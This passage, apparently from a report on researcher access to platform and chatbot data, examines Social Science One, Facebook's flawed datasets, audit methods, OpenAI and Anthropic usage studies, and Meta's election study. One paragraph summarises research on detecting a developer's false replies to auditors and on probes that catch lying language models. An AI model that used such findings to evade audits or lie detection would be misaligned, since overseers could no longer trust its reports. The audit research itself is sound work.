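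King and Persily proposed to give access inside the company and freedom to publish to different people. A commission of senior academics would sign nondisclosure agreements, see whatever it needed inside the company, and give up the right to publish from it. The commission would work out which datasets could answer which questions and choose among applicants. The researchers it chose would receive only the data, but could publish without the company's approval. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had to tell the public, whether or not Facebook agreed. King and Persily founded Social Science One to run the arrangement. Eight foundations with differing politics paid for the research, and the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), an American nonprofit, handled the grants and organised peer review.

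Facebook kept some control. It appointed the first co-chairs jointly with the foundations, and it chose the general topic, social media's effect on democracy and elections. Facebook described the work as "entirely prospective", which excluded the 2016 American election that had caused much of the uproar. It could also intervene if a project threatened its legal obligations, its users' privacy or its competitive position. King and Persily argue that no company would take part without such rights.

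The grants programme opened in July 2018. The main dataset was to cover links shared on Facebook, with figures on who had seen, clicked and shared them. In April 2019, Facebook announced that more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions would get access (Schrage and Nayak 2019, *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy*). By August, 83 scholars had been approved, but Facebook had not delivered the full data. *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson 2019) quotes a letter in which the foundations complained that the scholars had only part of what Facebook had led them to expect, and that some could not complete their research. The foundations recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the full data by 30 September. The SSRC promised to pay the existing grants either way.

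On 18 September, Social Science One announced a "light" dataset. It covered about 32 million links and how often people had shared them publicly, but not who had seen or clicked them. The eight foundations considered this insufficient, and one of them, the Hewlett Foundation, announced that they would not extend their support and that the original project would close at the end of the year.

In December 2019 the co-chairs of Social Science One and their European advisers used their freedom to criticise Facebook publicly. Their statement called the situation "untenable" and the light dataset "extremely limited in scientific value". They also asked for independent auditors to verify the data platforms supply, because every finding depended on trusting that the data were complete and accurate.

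The full dataset arrived early in 2020, with more than 10 trillion figures on 38 million links. King and Persily write in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take two months, but it took twenty. Most of that time went on negotiations over privacy law. Facebook sometimes took the position that EU data protection law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing individual records, even without names. King and Persily disagreed, but conceded that Facebook, unlike them, had just had to pay a five-billion-dollar fine. Facebook's lawyers accepted differential privacy as a compromise. King and Persily also report that Facebook kept its promise to stay out of the choice of researchers and to leave their papers alone, so the protections for researchers' independence did work.

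The data were harder to use than researchers had hoped. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) explains that noise in the data can weaken, exaggerate or even reverse an apparent relationship between two variables. The paper offers corrections that give valid results with wider margins of error. Researchers also had to accept Facebook's conditions and work on its systems, and one professor told Times Higher Education that the terms made taking part not worth the effort.

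### What the minimum and the missing users did to the results

Besides adding noise, Facebook had left out every link with fewer than about 100 public shares, to keep private photo albums and payment links out of the data. Most of the debate had been about the noise, but Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021) showed in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* that the minimum could do more harm. They compared Facebook's data with a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen, which records every web page its members visit on their desktop computers. In each, they calculated the share of clicks on Facebook links that went to 624 sites that other researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified as sources of fake or low-quality news. That share was four times as high in Facebook's data as in the panel.

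They explain this by saying that people often share fake news publicly but rarely do so with shop advertisements or personal links, even ones that many others click on. Facebook's dataset included 84% of the panel's links to fake news, but only 50% of those to other news and 23% of the rest.

Weeks later a second problem emerged. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, one of the European advisers who had signed the 2019 statement, compared the data with a report Facebook had published on its most-viewed content. The two didn't match, according to Engadget. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out American users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. It blamed a technical error and told researchers that the data for other countries were sound. Researchers had by then been using the data for two years, according to The New York Times' *Facebook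 sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the original study's analysis with corrected data in an addendum. The table shows the percentage of clicks from Facebook that went to each kind of site in December 2018.

| Data | Fake news | Other news | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
| Facebook's data, first version | 10% | 38% | 52% |
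| Facebook's data, corrected | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| Nielsen panel, only links that are also in Facebook's data | 7% | 39% | 55% |

Restoring half of the American users lowered the fake news figure from 10% to 7%. The remaining gap between 7% and 2.5% probably comes from the minimum, because applying the same minimum to the panel also gives 7%. So this privacy rule, which Facebook had announced openly, distorted the statistic more than the error that made the news. The error also made Facebook look worse than it was, so it was more likely an accident than a cover-up.

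The 100-share minimum also distorted comparisons between countries and over time. A false story reaches 100 shares more easily in India than in a small country, so larger countries can appear to have more fake news. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examined 46 countries between 2017 and 2021 and found nearly identical trends in very different places, probably because Facebook had changed how it ranked posts, which changed the chance that a link would reach 100 shares. An apparent surge at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic was largely the end of a rise that had begun in mid-2019.

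Allen and colleagues suggest dropping the minimum number of shares and relying on noise alone, or naming only the website when a link has too few shares. Similarly, a chatbot company could count small clusters under their parent category instead of deleting them.

The commission apparently did not catch the missing users, even with access to the inside of the company. In both cases, researchers found the problem because they had a second source for comparison. Chatbot researchers have few such sources. The 300 ChatGPT histories donated for *Bowling with ChatGPT* are one, but they are far too few to check a figure about a rare harm.

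### How much an audit can lose

Facebook's case concerned one dataset. Zaccour and colleagues tested restricted data more systematically, on the simple task of checking whether a model treats two racial groups differently. They trained one model to predict which of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They kept 30% of each dataset for the audit and measured the gap between the groups using all the audit data. Then they restricted the data in various ways, measured the gap again, and repeated the process over 100 random splits. They also made versions of each case with a large artificial gap.

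Totals with noise worked well. The auditor received only a table of the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group. The conclusions were reliable even at a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 with more than 5,000 people, but $\varepsilon$ had to be about 0.5 with 1,000 people. This fits the arithmetic above, because a gap between two large groups depends on large counts. Such tables can also be enough in practice. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such tables to examine the algorithm that Dutch tax authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in court.

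Individual records gave good results if they were complete and there were enough of them. In small samples, the auditor could identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. When the true gap was seven percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500. Large gaps also shrank or vanished if the company removed an important input before the auditor ran the records through the model. Auditors usually don't know the full list of inputs, so they would not notice the removal.

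Synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble the real ones statistically, did worst. Companies and consultants promote them as a way to share individual-level data safely. In every test, at most 8% of the estimates from synthetic data fell within the range that the complete data gave. Whenever the groups differed, the synthetic data understated the gap. One of the four generators, PrivBayes, produced data that showed the groups as equal whether or not they were.

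The tests used yes-or-no models with a known correct answer, and nobody has run them on chat logs. Still, most of the failures favoured the company. A company that supplies poor data can look both cooperative and fair. Zaccour and colleagues want noisy totals to be public by default and auditors to get real individual-level records as well. *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a summary of the study, recommends secure environments and remote analysis as a compromise.

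### Sending the question to the data

In remote analysis, the records stay with the company. The researcher writes code, and the company checks that it won't reveal anything about individuals, runs it, and returns only the results. Researchers can test their code on synthetic data before they submit it. Pymetrics did something similar when it ran its models for Bommasani and colleagues.

When a company runs researchers' code on its own data, the analysis can use complete records, so it avoids much of the loss that Zaccour and colleagues measured. But the researchers can't browse the data for things they didn't expect, and they need the company's help for every follow-up question. The company also learns what they suspect before they have shown it. They have to trust that the company ran their code unchanged on the correct records.

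Secure enclaves address part of this problem. An enclave is an area of a processor sealed off from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. The chip can issue a signed certificate identifying the program that ran inside. A researcher can therefore verify that the company didn't alter the code, and the company doesn't have to show anyone the data.

OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* describes what enclaves might achieve when combined with differential privacy and cryptographic methods. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops such tools, gives the example of a researcher studying whether an AI system affects people's mental health. The company holds the usage records and a public agency holds the health records, and neither can let its data leave. With these techniques, the researcher could run one analysis across both sets of records without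 seeing either. The data for the loneliness question are split in the same way, with a university holding the survey answers.

OpenMined has worked with LinkedIn, Dailymotion and X on giving outside researchers this kind of access to the companies' recommendation systems. It cites a project of the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online, as proof that the approach is viable. However, OpenMined makes the tools it is assessing, and its statement includes no findings from these pilots, none of which involved a chatbot. OpenMined also says the technology is not yet widely deployed and needs work to make it robust.

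An enclave also can't verify that the company loaded the right data. It could certify that a program ran correctly on a file missing half the users, so it would not have caught Facebook's 2021 error.

Researchers can look for signs of false answers in the answers themselves, but this takes more access than companies usually give. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who sometimes replied to a query with the model's response to a different input. They built 1,500 small classifiers and trained a neural network, the auditor's probe, to detect the false replies. They scored the probe by how often it would rank a false reply as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it scored about 0.5, however large it was and however many queries it could make.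 Access to the model's raw score improved the probe's result by 0.08 on average. Access to the model's hidden layers, where it does its intermediate calculations, added about another 0.11, which still left many false replies undetected.

Internal access mattered much less for estimating a gap between two groups, where extra queries and a larger probe helped the auditor more. This is consistent with Zaccour and colleagues' finding on sample size. For detecting lies by four open-weight language models, access again mattered most, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.92 for a probe with that layer and only 100 transcripts. With both the layer and 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. More transcripts therefore made up for only part of the missing access, except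 with one of the four models. An auditor who can't get full access would lose little by using only that layer.

Lie detection would probably work less well in practice. On kinds of lies that they had not seen in training, the probes averaged only 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and for some of these lies more data or deeper access made the results worse. Some of the paper's plots also show only the best of 64 runs, chosen on the test data, which overstates the auditor's performance. Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to records of real use, though they suggest deployment logs as an extension of their method.

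## What joint studies of chatbots have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how emotional use of ChatGPT affects people, using a randomised trial and an analysis of usage records. They published two papers on this work in spring 2025. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the four-week trial of 981 people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) summarises the trial and adds the analysis of usage records.

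### The trial

The participants were adults in the United States. Each got a ChatGPT account set up for the study, and $100 for completing it. They had to use the account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text only, a "neutral" voice instructed to be formal and composed, or an "engaging" voice instructed to be spirited and to reflect the user's emotions. They also randomly assigned the kind of conversation. Some participants could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for), and some received a non-personal one (such as budgeting). This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

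The table gives the main results in points on each scale. The second column gives the standard deviation, which shows how much participants differed from each other at the start.

| Outcome and scale | Standard deviation | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 0.77 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
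| Socialising with people (0–5) | 0.92 | no clear difference | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | 0.73 | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 0.35 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. The largest was for the engaging voice, whose users ended up 0.11 points less dependent, about 15% of a standard deviation. The effects on loneliness were at most 5% of a standard deviation. The topics also made little difference. People given personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points less dependent.

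The advantage of voice may be smaller still, because the comparison holds daily use constant. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes with text, so someone who spent six minutes a day was a typical voice user but an unusually keen text user. If keen users tend to do worse for reasons unrelated to the format, this comparison makes text look worse than it is. The researchers also had to estimate text users' time from the gaps between messages, which Phang and colleagues acknowledge can understate it. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time, would have avoided both problems.

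The study also did not measure dependence or problematic use until a week in, so its analysis can miss changes during that week.

Only the last column of the table bears on whether heavy use makes people lonely, and its data isn't experimental. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the five minutes, so the trial can't separate cause from effect. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was also fairly weak, at −0.22, so usage accounts for about 5% of the variation. There were few heavy users to study, since average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the highest was 28.

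Across all groups, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers can't say whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused these changes. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial of the companion chatbot Replika, included a control group without AI, which researchers can add without a company's help.

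Another weakness is that only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study under its rules, which excluded anyone who didn't keep to the assigned version. The smallest of the nine groups still had 99 people, so no version lost far more than the others. But people who will do a daily task for a month may differ from ordinary users.

### Three million conversations

OpenAI built 25 classifiers to analyze the usage records. Each is a prompt that has a language model answer a question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support or whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. OpenAI ran the classifiers on more than three million voice conversations without anyone reading the text. Half of the users compared were a random sample of voice users. The other half were "power users", people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced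 Voice Mode on at least one day.

Emotional use was highly concentrated among a few users. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 power users, most of them English speakers. Most of the classifiers for emotional use almost never fired for the majority of these users, often in less than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few users they fired in more than half of all conversations. A random sample of ChatGPT users could easily miss such people.

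Phang and colleagues also followed the power users over time. Levels of emotional content stayed flat or fell for most of them and rose for a small group. The researchers could not tell from the records whether the chatbot or something in these users' lives caused the rise, which is the same difficulty as in the trial.

OpenAI had checked the classifiers only against a small set of internal examples, but a user survey provided a second check. A pop-up on the ChatGPT website drew 4,076 replies, and OpenAI could link about 400 people's answers to their English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the labels measure something real. However, people chose whether to answer, and the pop-up appeared only on the web, while Advanced Voice Mode had started out on phones.

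The most useful result required both the records and the trial. In an early sample of almost 400,000 conversations from the records, voice chats triggered most classifiers between three and ten times as often as text chats. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, text conversations had the most emotional content overall. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional contact choose voice. The records alone might have suggested that voice draws people into emotional conversations.

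### What needed OpenAI's cooperation

Outsiders could have run much of the trial. Payments to participants who finished totaled about $98,000, and the instructions for both voices are public. But OpenAI could turn off voice on an account, fix its settings in advance and log every message. Participants agreed to share their conversations, and OpenAI removed personal details before the MIT team received them.

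The analysis of the records depended on OpenAI, because no outsider could have found the heaviest users among 400 million, shown them a survey and matched their answers to their conversations. MIT had much less say in this analysis than in the trial. According to the paper's note on contributions, OpenAI's staff built the classifiers and analysed the records, while MIT's researchers advised on the survey questions. Both teams worked on the design and analysis of the trial, which MIT could largely have done without OpenAI.

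### How people use ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025) is the largest study of ChatGPT's consumer version. Its seven authors come from OpenAI, Harvard and Duke. All of them except David Deming of Harvard list OpenAI as an affiliation, and one, Aaron Chatterji, is its chief economist. The study is therefore closer to company research with an academic co-author than to the pymetrics study, in which the company supplied data to a university team.

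The authors sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted the message into one of 24 topics, with up to ten earlier messages as context. None of the authors read any messages. They left out:

- business, enterprise and education accounts;
- people who said they were under 18;
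- people who had opted out of having their chats used for training;
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in;
- deleted conversations, and accounts that were banned or deactivated.

By July 2025, 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and tutoring or teaching alone about 10%. Among active users with a recognisably male or female first name, the share with a male name fell from about 80% early on to 48% by June 2025.

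Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. In his newsletter, Forklightning, Deming uses this figure to dispute a widely read article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on posts in online forums, so the logs are clearly better evidence of what is common. But 1.9% of the 2.6 billion messages that people sent each day in June 2025 is about 50 million a day. The share of messages also doesn't measure how many people depend on the chatbot, and Phang and colleagues found that a few users account for much of the emotional use. If people are more likely to delete intimate conversations, the true share is higher.

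It's also hard to know how accurate the 1.9% is. The researchers tested their classifiers against human judgements of WildChat conversations, because those are public. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study's methods, puts the number of test conversations at 149. If WildChat had the same mix of topics as ChatGPT, only about three of these would have been about relationships, too few to tell how often the classifier gets that topic wrong.

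The human judges didn't agree well with each other either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, they scored 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on whether the user was satisfied. The authors report that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one in July 2025. That ratio deserves little weight, because the judges agreed so little on satisfaction. The satisfaction classifier is also the only one whose prompt the authors did not publish. The broad findings about what people use ChatGPT for are much more reliable, because errors of a few percentage points would not change them.

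### Matching chats with jobs

To find out how use varies by occupation, the authors needed information OpenAI didn't have. A vendor collected public data on the jobs and education of about 130,000 users and put it in a data clean room, a system that lets two parties run calculations across their records without seeing each other's. A committee of six co-authors and then the vendor had to approve each query. The system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

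The matched data showed that educated users in well-paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work, and that "making decisions and solving problems" ranked first or second among work activities in every occupation with enough data to compare. The study also shows that a chatbot company can link its logs to outside information without handing over the logs. OpenMined proposes a similar approach for linking usage records to health data.

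But the arrangement was a weak check on the company. Only one author had no OpenAI affiliation, so at least five of the six committee members must have had one. The vendor also deleted the job data when the study ended. This protected users, but nobody, including the authors, can now rerun the analysis on the same data.

### Series that the companies publish themselves

Anthropic does the analysis for its Economic Index itself and publishes aggregated data. It uses automated labels, as in Clio, to match conversations with work tasks. Anthropic (2025) released the first dataset in February 2025 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and has updated it several times since.

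Earlier releases sampled conversations from a single week. Anthropic (2026) switched to daily sampling in the June 2026 edition, which shows patterns that a week would miss. For example, personal use of its chat and Cowork products rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common just before the American filing deadline as on an average day in May.

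That edition also has a survey linked to usage, like the one in the OpenAI and MIT project but much larger, with about 9,700 respondents. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions from each. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. People whose careers are going well may be more willing to delegate, so this doesn't show that delegation is good for careers. Anthropic excluded infrequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells Claude, and outsiders can't check the finding against the individual records.

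Anthropic's figures for programming are much higher than OpenAI's. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but Chatterji and colleagues cite an Anthropic paper in which it was 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Part of the gap arises because the OpenAI figure covers all messages, not just those about work. But even among work messages, ChatGPT's whole "technical help" category, which also includes mathematics and data analysis, was only about 10% in July 2025. Most of the difference probably reflects who uses each product. A researcher who has an agreement with only one of these companies could therefore get a quite misleading idea of what people do with chatbots.

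OpenAI launched its counterpart, Signals, in 2026. Anyone may reuse and adapt the figures in *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which Deming again co-authored. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* uses them to track the share of messages from people aged 35 and over in 111 countries. Economists could combine such figures with national statistics on employment or wages, but neither company's totals can show what happens to individual users.

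### Who controlled each step

The entries on publication in this table are mostly inferences from who wrote and published each study.

| Study | Who chose the question | Who handled the raw data | Who could stop publication | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-week trial | OpenAI and MIT together | OpenAI, then MIT without personal details | Unclear; staff of both are co-authors | Mostly, with new participants but less control over accounts |
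| Voice conversations and survey | OpenAI, with MIT's advice on the survey | OpenAI, through automated classifiers | Probably OpenAI | No; the prompts are public but the records aren't |
| ChatGPT messages and jobs | The authors, nearly all at OpenAI | OpenAI's software for messages, a vendor for job data | Probably OpenAI | Only the labelling, on public chats |
| OpenAI Signals | OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors | OpenAI | OpenAI | No, but anyone can reanalyse the totals |
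| Anthropic Economic Index | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No, but anyone can reanalyse the totals |

The trial is the only one of the five studies in which people outside the company worked with actual conversations. It is also the only one that used volunteers who had agreed to this, which suggests that consent did more than the partnership to give outsiders access to the data. Privacy is a good reason for a company to keep outsiders from reading ordinary users' conversations, but as a result nobody independent has checked the labels that the findings depend on.

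Chatterji and colleagues offer their code on request and have published labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. A sceptic can use these to check whether the classifiers label messages sensibly, but not whether OpenAI drew the sample as described or whether some users were missing from it, the kind of error that went unnoticed in Facebook's data for two years.

### What the studies cover

All of these studies cover ordinary use of general-purpose chatbots, mostly by adults, and are strongest on work and everyday tasks. They also partly cover some subjects that seem to be missing.

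Strauss and colleagues noted that Anthropic's analyses left out business use through APIs, but the Economic Index has included it since September 2025. Anthropic (2026) describes this traffic as mostly from businesses, and the June edition reports it separately. The data cover only customers who connect to Anthropic directly, not companies that get Claude through another firm's cloud service. OpenAI also publishes updates on business use, and its *Research and analysis* lists briefings on how enterprises adopt its products. The study of ChatGPT messages leaves out both business accounts and the API. It found that technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of messages in a year, but Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents, which the study didn't cover.

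The exclusion of minors is a clearer gap. The trial admitted only adults, the study of ChatGPT messages dropped anyone who gave an age under 18, and the usage shares in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* cover only over-18s. The data presumably include some teenagers who lied about their age, but nobody can separate them from the adults. The results on loneliness and dependence may not hold for minors.

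None of the 24 topics in the ChatGPT study is specific to self-harm. The emotional classifiers cover related subjects, such as loneliness, vulnerability and requests for support, but the published prompts for the 25 classifiers used on the records don't cover self-harm either. Conversations about it would be scattered across other labels. The ChatGPT study also excluded deleted chats and banned accounts, which may have removed some of the most serious cases.

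None of the three OpenAI studies from 2025 examined advertising. The closest they came was a topic category for products people might buy, which let researchers count shopping questions but not measure whether a sponsored answer changes what someone buys. Testing that would require an experiment that shows advertisements to only some users, and only OpenAI could run it on its own product.

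## The Meta election study as a test of independence

Meta ran an experiment of this kind with outside academics before the 2020 presidential election, removing political advertisements from the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of Americans. The experiment was part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study. The study predates ChatGPT, but it is relevant because it examined algorithms in everyday use and the academics depended on Meta for almost everything. It is also the best-documented partnership on such a system, because an outside observer followed it for three years and then criticised it publicly.

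### The terms

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the study in August 2020. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chaired committees at Social Science One, led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. The company promised not to pay any of the 17 academics. It could review their papers and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject a paper. Both sides also had to pre-register their studies by writing down the hypotheses in advance, so that readers could see whether a result was missing.

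*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experiment's lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis plan and controlled the text, and that Meta could not block any result. Meta paid for recruitment, participants' fees and data collection, while universities and foundations paid for expenses such as research assistants. Meta's staff wrote the code that prepared the raw platform data for analysis, and the academics reviewed and approved it.

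The promise to publish everything had no deadline. Facebook expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, but they came out in July 2023. The lead researchers told Columbia Journalism Review that sorting the data had taken much longer than expected and that the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 had extended the project. In *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, a guide updated in May 2025, Iyer (2023) counts six published papers out of about 16 planned. Under the announced terms, the pre-registered plans become public only with the results, so if a paper never appears, outsiders can't see what it was going to test.

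### Three experiments

Meta placed invitations in users' feeds in August and September 2020. About 194,000 people on Facebook, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation, agreed to take part. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed participants before and after the election. The researchers randomly assigned them to keep their normal feed or receive an altered one.

The table covers three of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations (SD) in the last column. Affective polarisation is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one.

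| Change to the feed | Duration | What people saw on Facebook | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of the algorithm's ranking | Three months | Share of untrustworthy content up by more than two-thirds, uncivil content down by almost half | No detectable effect, margin of about ±0.03 SD |
| No reshared posts | Three months | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No detectable effect, margin of about ±0.03 SD |
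| Other advertisements in place of political ones | Six weeks | No political advertisements, instead of 23 a week on average | No detectable effect; the data rule out more than 0.043 SD |

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, also found that people spent much less time on both platforms when the newest posts came first. The one clear effect of removing reshares beyond the platform was that participants knew less about the news, by 0.07 SD. George Washington University's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) notes some uncertainty about whether this would hold for all users. That caution applies more widely, since participants in the reshares experiment's control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. The researchers reweighted their results to correct for such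 differences, but weighting can't correct for whatever led these few people to agree to take part.

The advertising experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It found no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates. One likely reason is that presidential advertisements mostly reached people who already supported the party. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46% were for fundraising and only 26% were for persuasion. Campaigns may still have spent their money well, because the data can't rule out a gain of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 of spending, and Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of about six for television.

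The polarisation results are also easy to over-interpret. Allcott and colleagues cite a figure that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If Facebook had caused all of that growth at a steady rate, its effect over six weeks would be about 0.0024 SD, roughly a twelfth of the smallest effect the feed experiments could detect. Cunningham (2023) adds that the experiments changed one person's feed but not their friends' and family's, and that Facebook had already reduced partisan content before they began. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. He still doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation, partly because polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed and much of the later growth was among people who were not online.

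A later experiment on X suggests another reason for the null result on feeds. *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) describes how researchers working without the company's help randomly assigned 4,965 users to one of X's two feed settings for seven weeks in 2023 and paid them to keep to it. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on current issues to the right by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off had almost no effect. The researchers attribute this to people continuing to follow accounts that the algorithm introduced them to. The Meta study only switched the algorithm off, so it may have tested whether a feed's influence wears off rather than whether the feed has any influence. However, X in 2023 was a different product from Facebook in 2020, and the X study focused on views about specific issues.

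### The observer's verdict

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed 350 online research meetings, conducted 41 interviews and had access to emails, drafts and the project's governing documents. In a commentary in *Science* in July 2023, he called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking" and their results trustworthy. But he wrote that the project was not a model for future work, because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta. He gave his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

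The academics never had the raw data about individual users because they wanted no financial ties to Meta. Academics who work with social media companies often get that access by becoming temporary employees. This team could instead check Meta's code and watch over a shared screen while its researchers ran an analysis. An outsider can catch a mistake in the code this way, but might not notice that records went missing before the code ran, as happened with Facebook's links dataset. Refusing financial ties did more for the academics' reputation than any other safeguard, but it also made the data harder to check.

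The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything more. One team wanted data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused to provide it at the individual level. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He saw Meta's staff freely offer suggestions about methods, and he and several of the academics told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data the academics requested.

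Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. The recommendation had an innocent reason, because the experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal, and the academics agreed to it. But the first papers attracted headlines such as "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics", and later papers were unlikely to get as much attention.

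Meta also refused to let the academics invent new features that might reduce polarisation. They could test a chronological feed or have people stop using Facebook, but not a better ranking system. The study therefore provides limited evidence about remedies, because a feed designed to reduce polarisation might work even if a chronological one doesn't.

Wagner also objected to the rule against pay. The American academics could use their universities' money for research assistants and even a public relations firm, but experts in many other countries could not afford to work on those terms. He also thought the project had started too late. The opportunity came in spring 2020, and the team had to rush to design the studies before the election.

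None of these objections identifies a wrong result, and Wagner doesn't claim that they do. But he wrote in his commentary that independence by permission "is not independent at all", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). That seems too strong for a team that chose its methods and controlled its papers. It is more accurate for the next team, because Meta is free to refuse it access. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) reports that Meta said it had no plans to allow a similar study of the 2024 election.

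### The emergency changes

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared that feed with Facebook's normal ranking. But around the election, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some of which changed that ranking by pushing down unreliable news and posts likely to incite violence. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures in their paper.

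In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency measures. They used the links dataset that Facebook had built with Social Science One to measure views of trustworthy and untrustworthy news over about a year. From 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of views was about 24% lower. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of that difference, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation.

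If the measures cut the untrustworthy share in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed's share would have been about $0.591 / 0.76 \approx 0.78$ of the chronological feed's. That is 22% lower, instead of the 41% the paper reported. This is a rough estimate, and the correction would be smaller because the drop began almost halfway through the experiment.

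The 24% figure is uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues define untrustworthy content differently from the original paper, and they acknowledge that a surge in false claims after the election may have affected their estimate. The dataset also excludes links with fewer than 100 shares, which could exaggerate the drop because the measures may have kept some unreliable links below that threshold.

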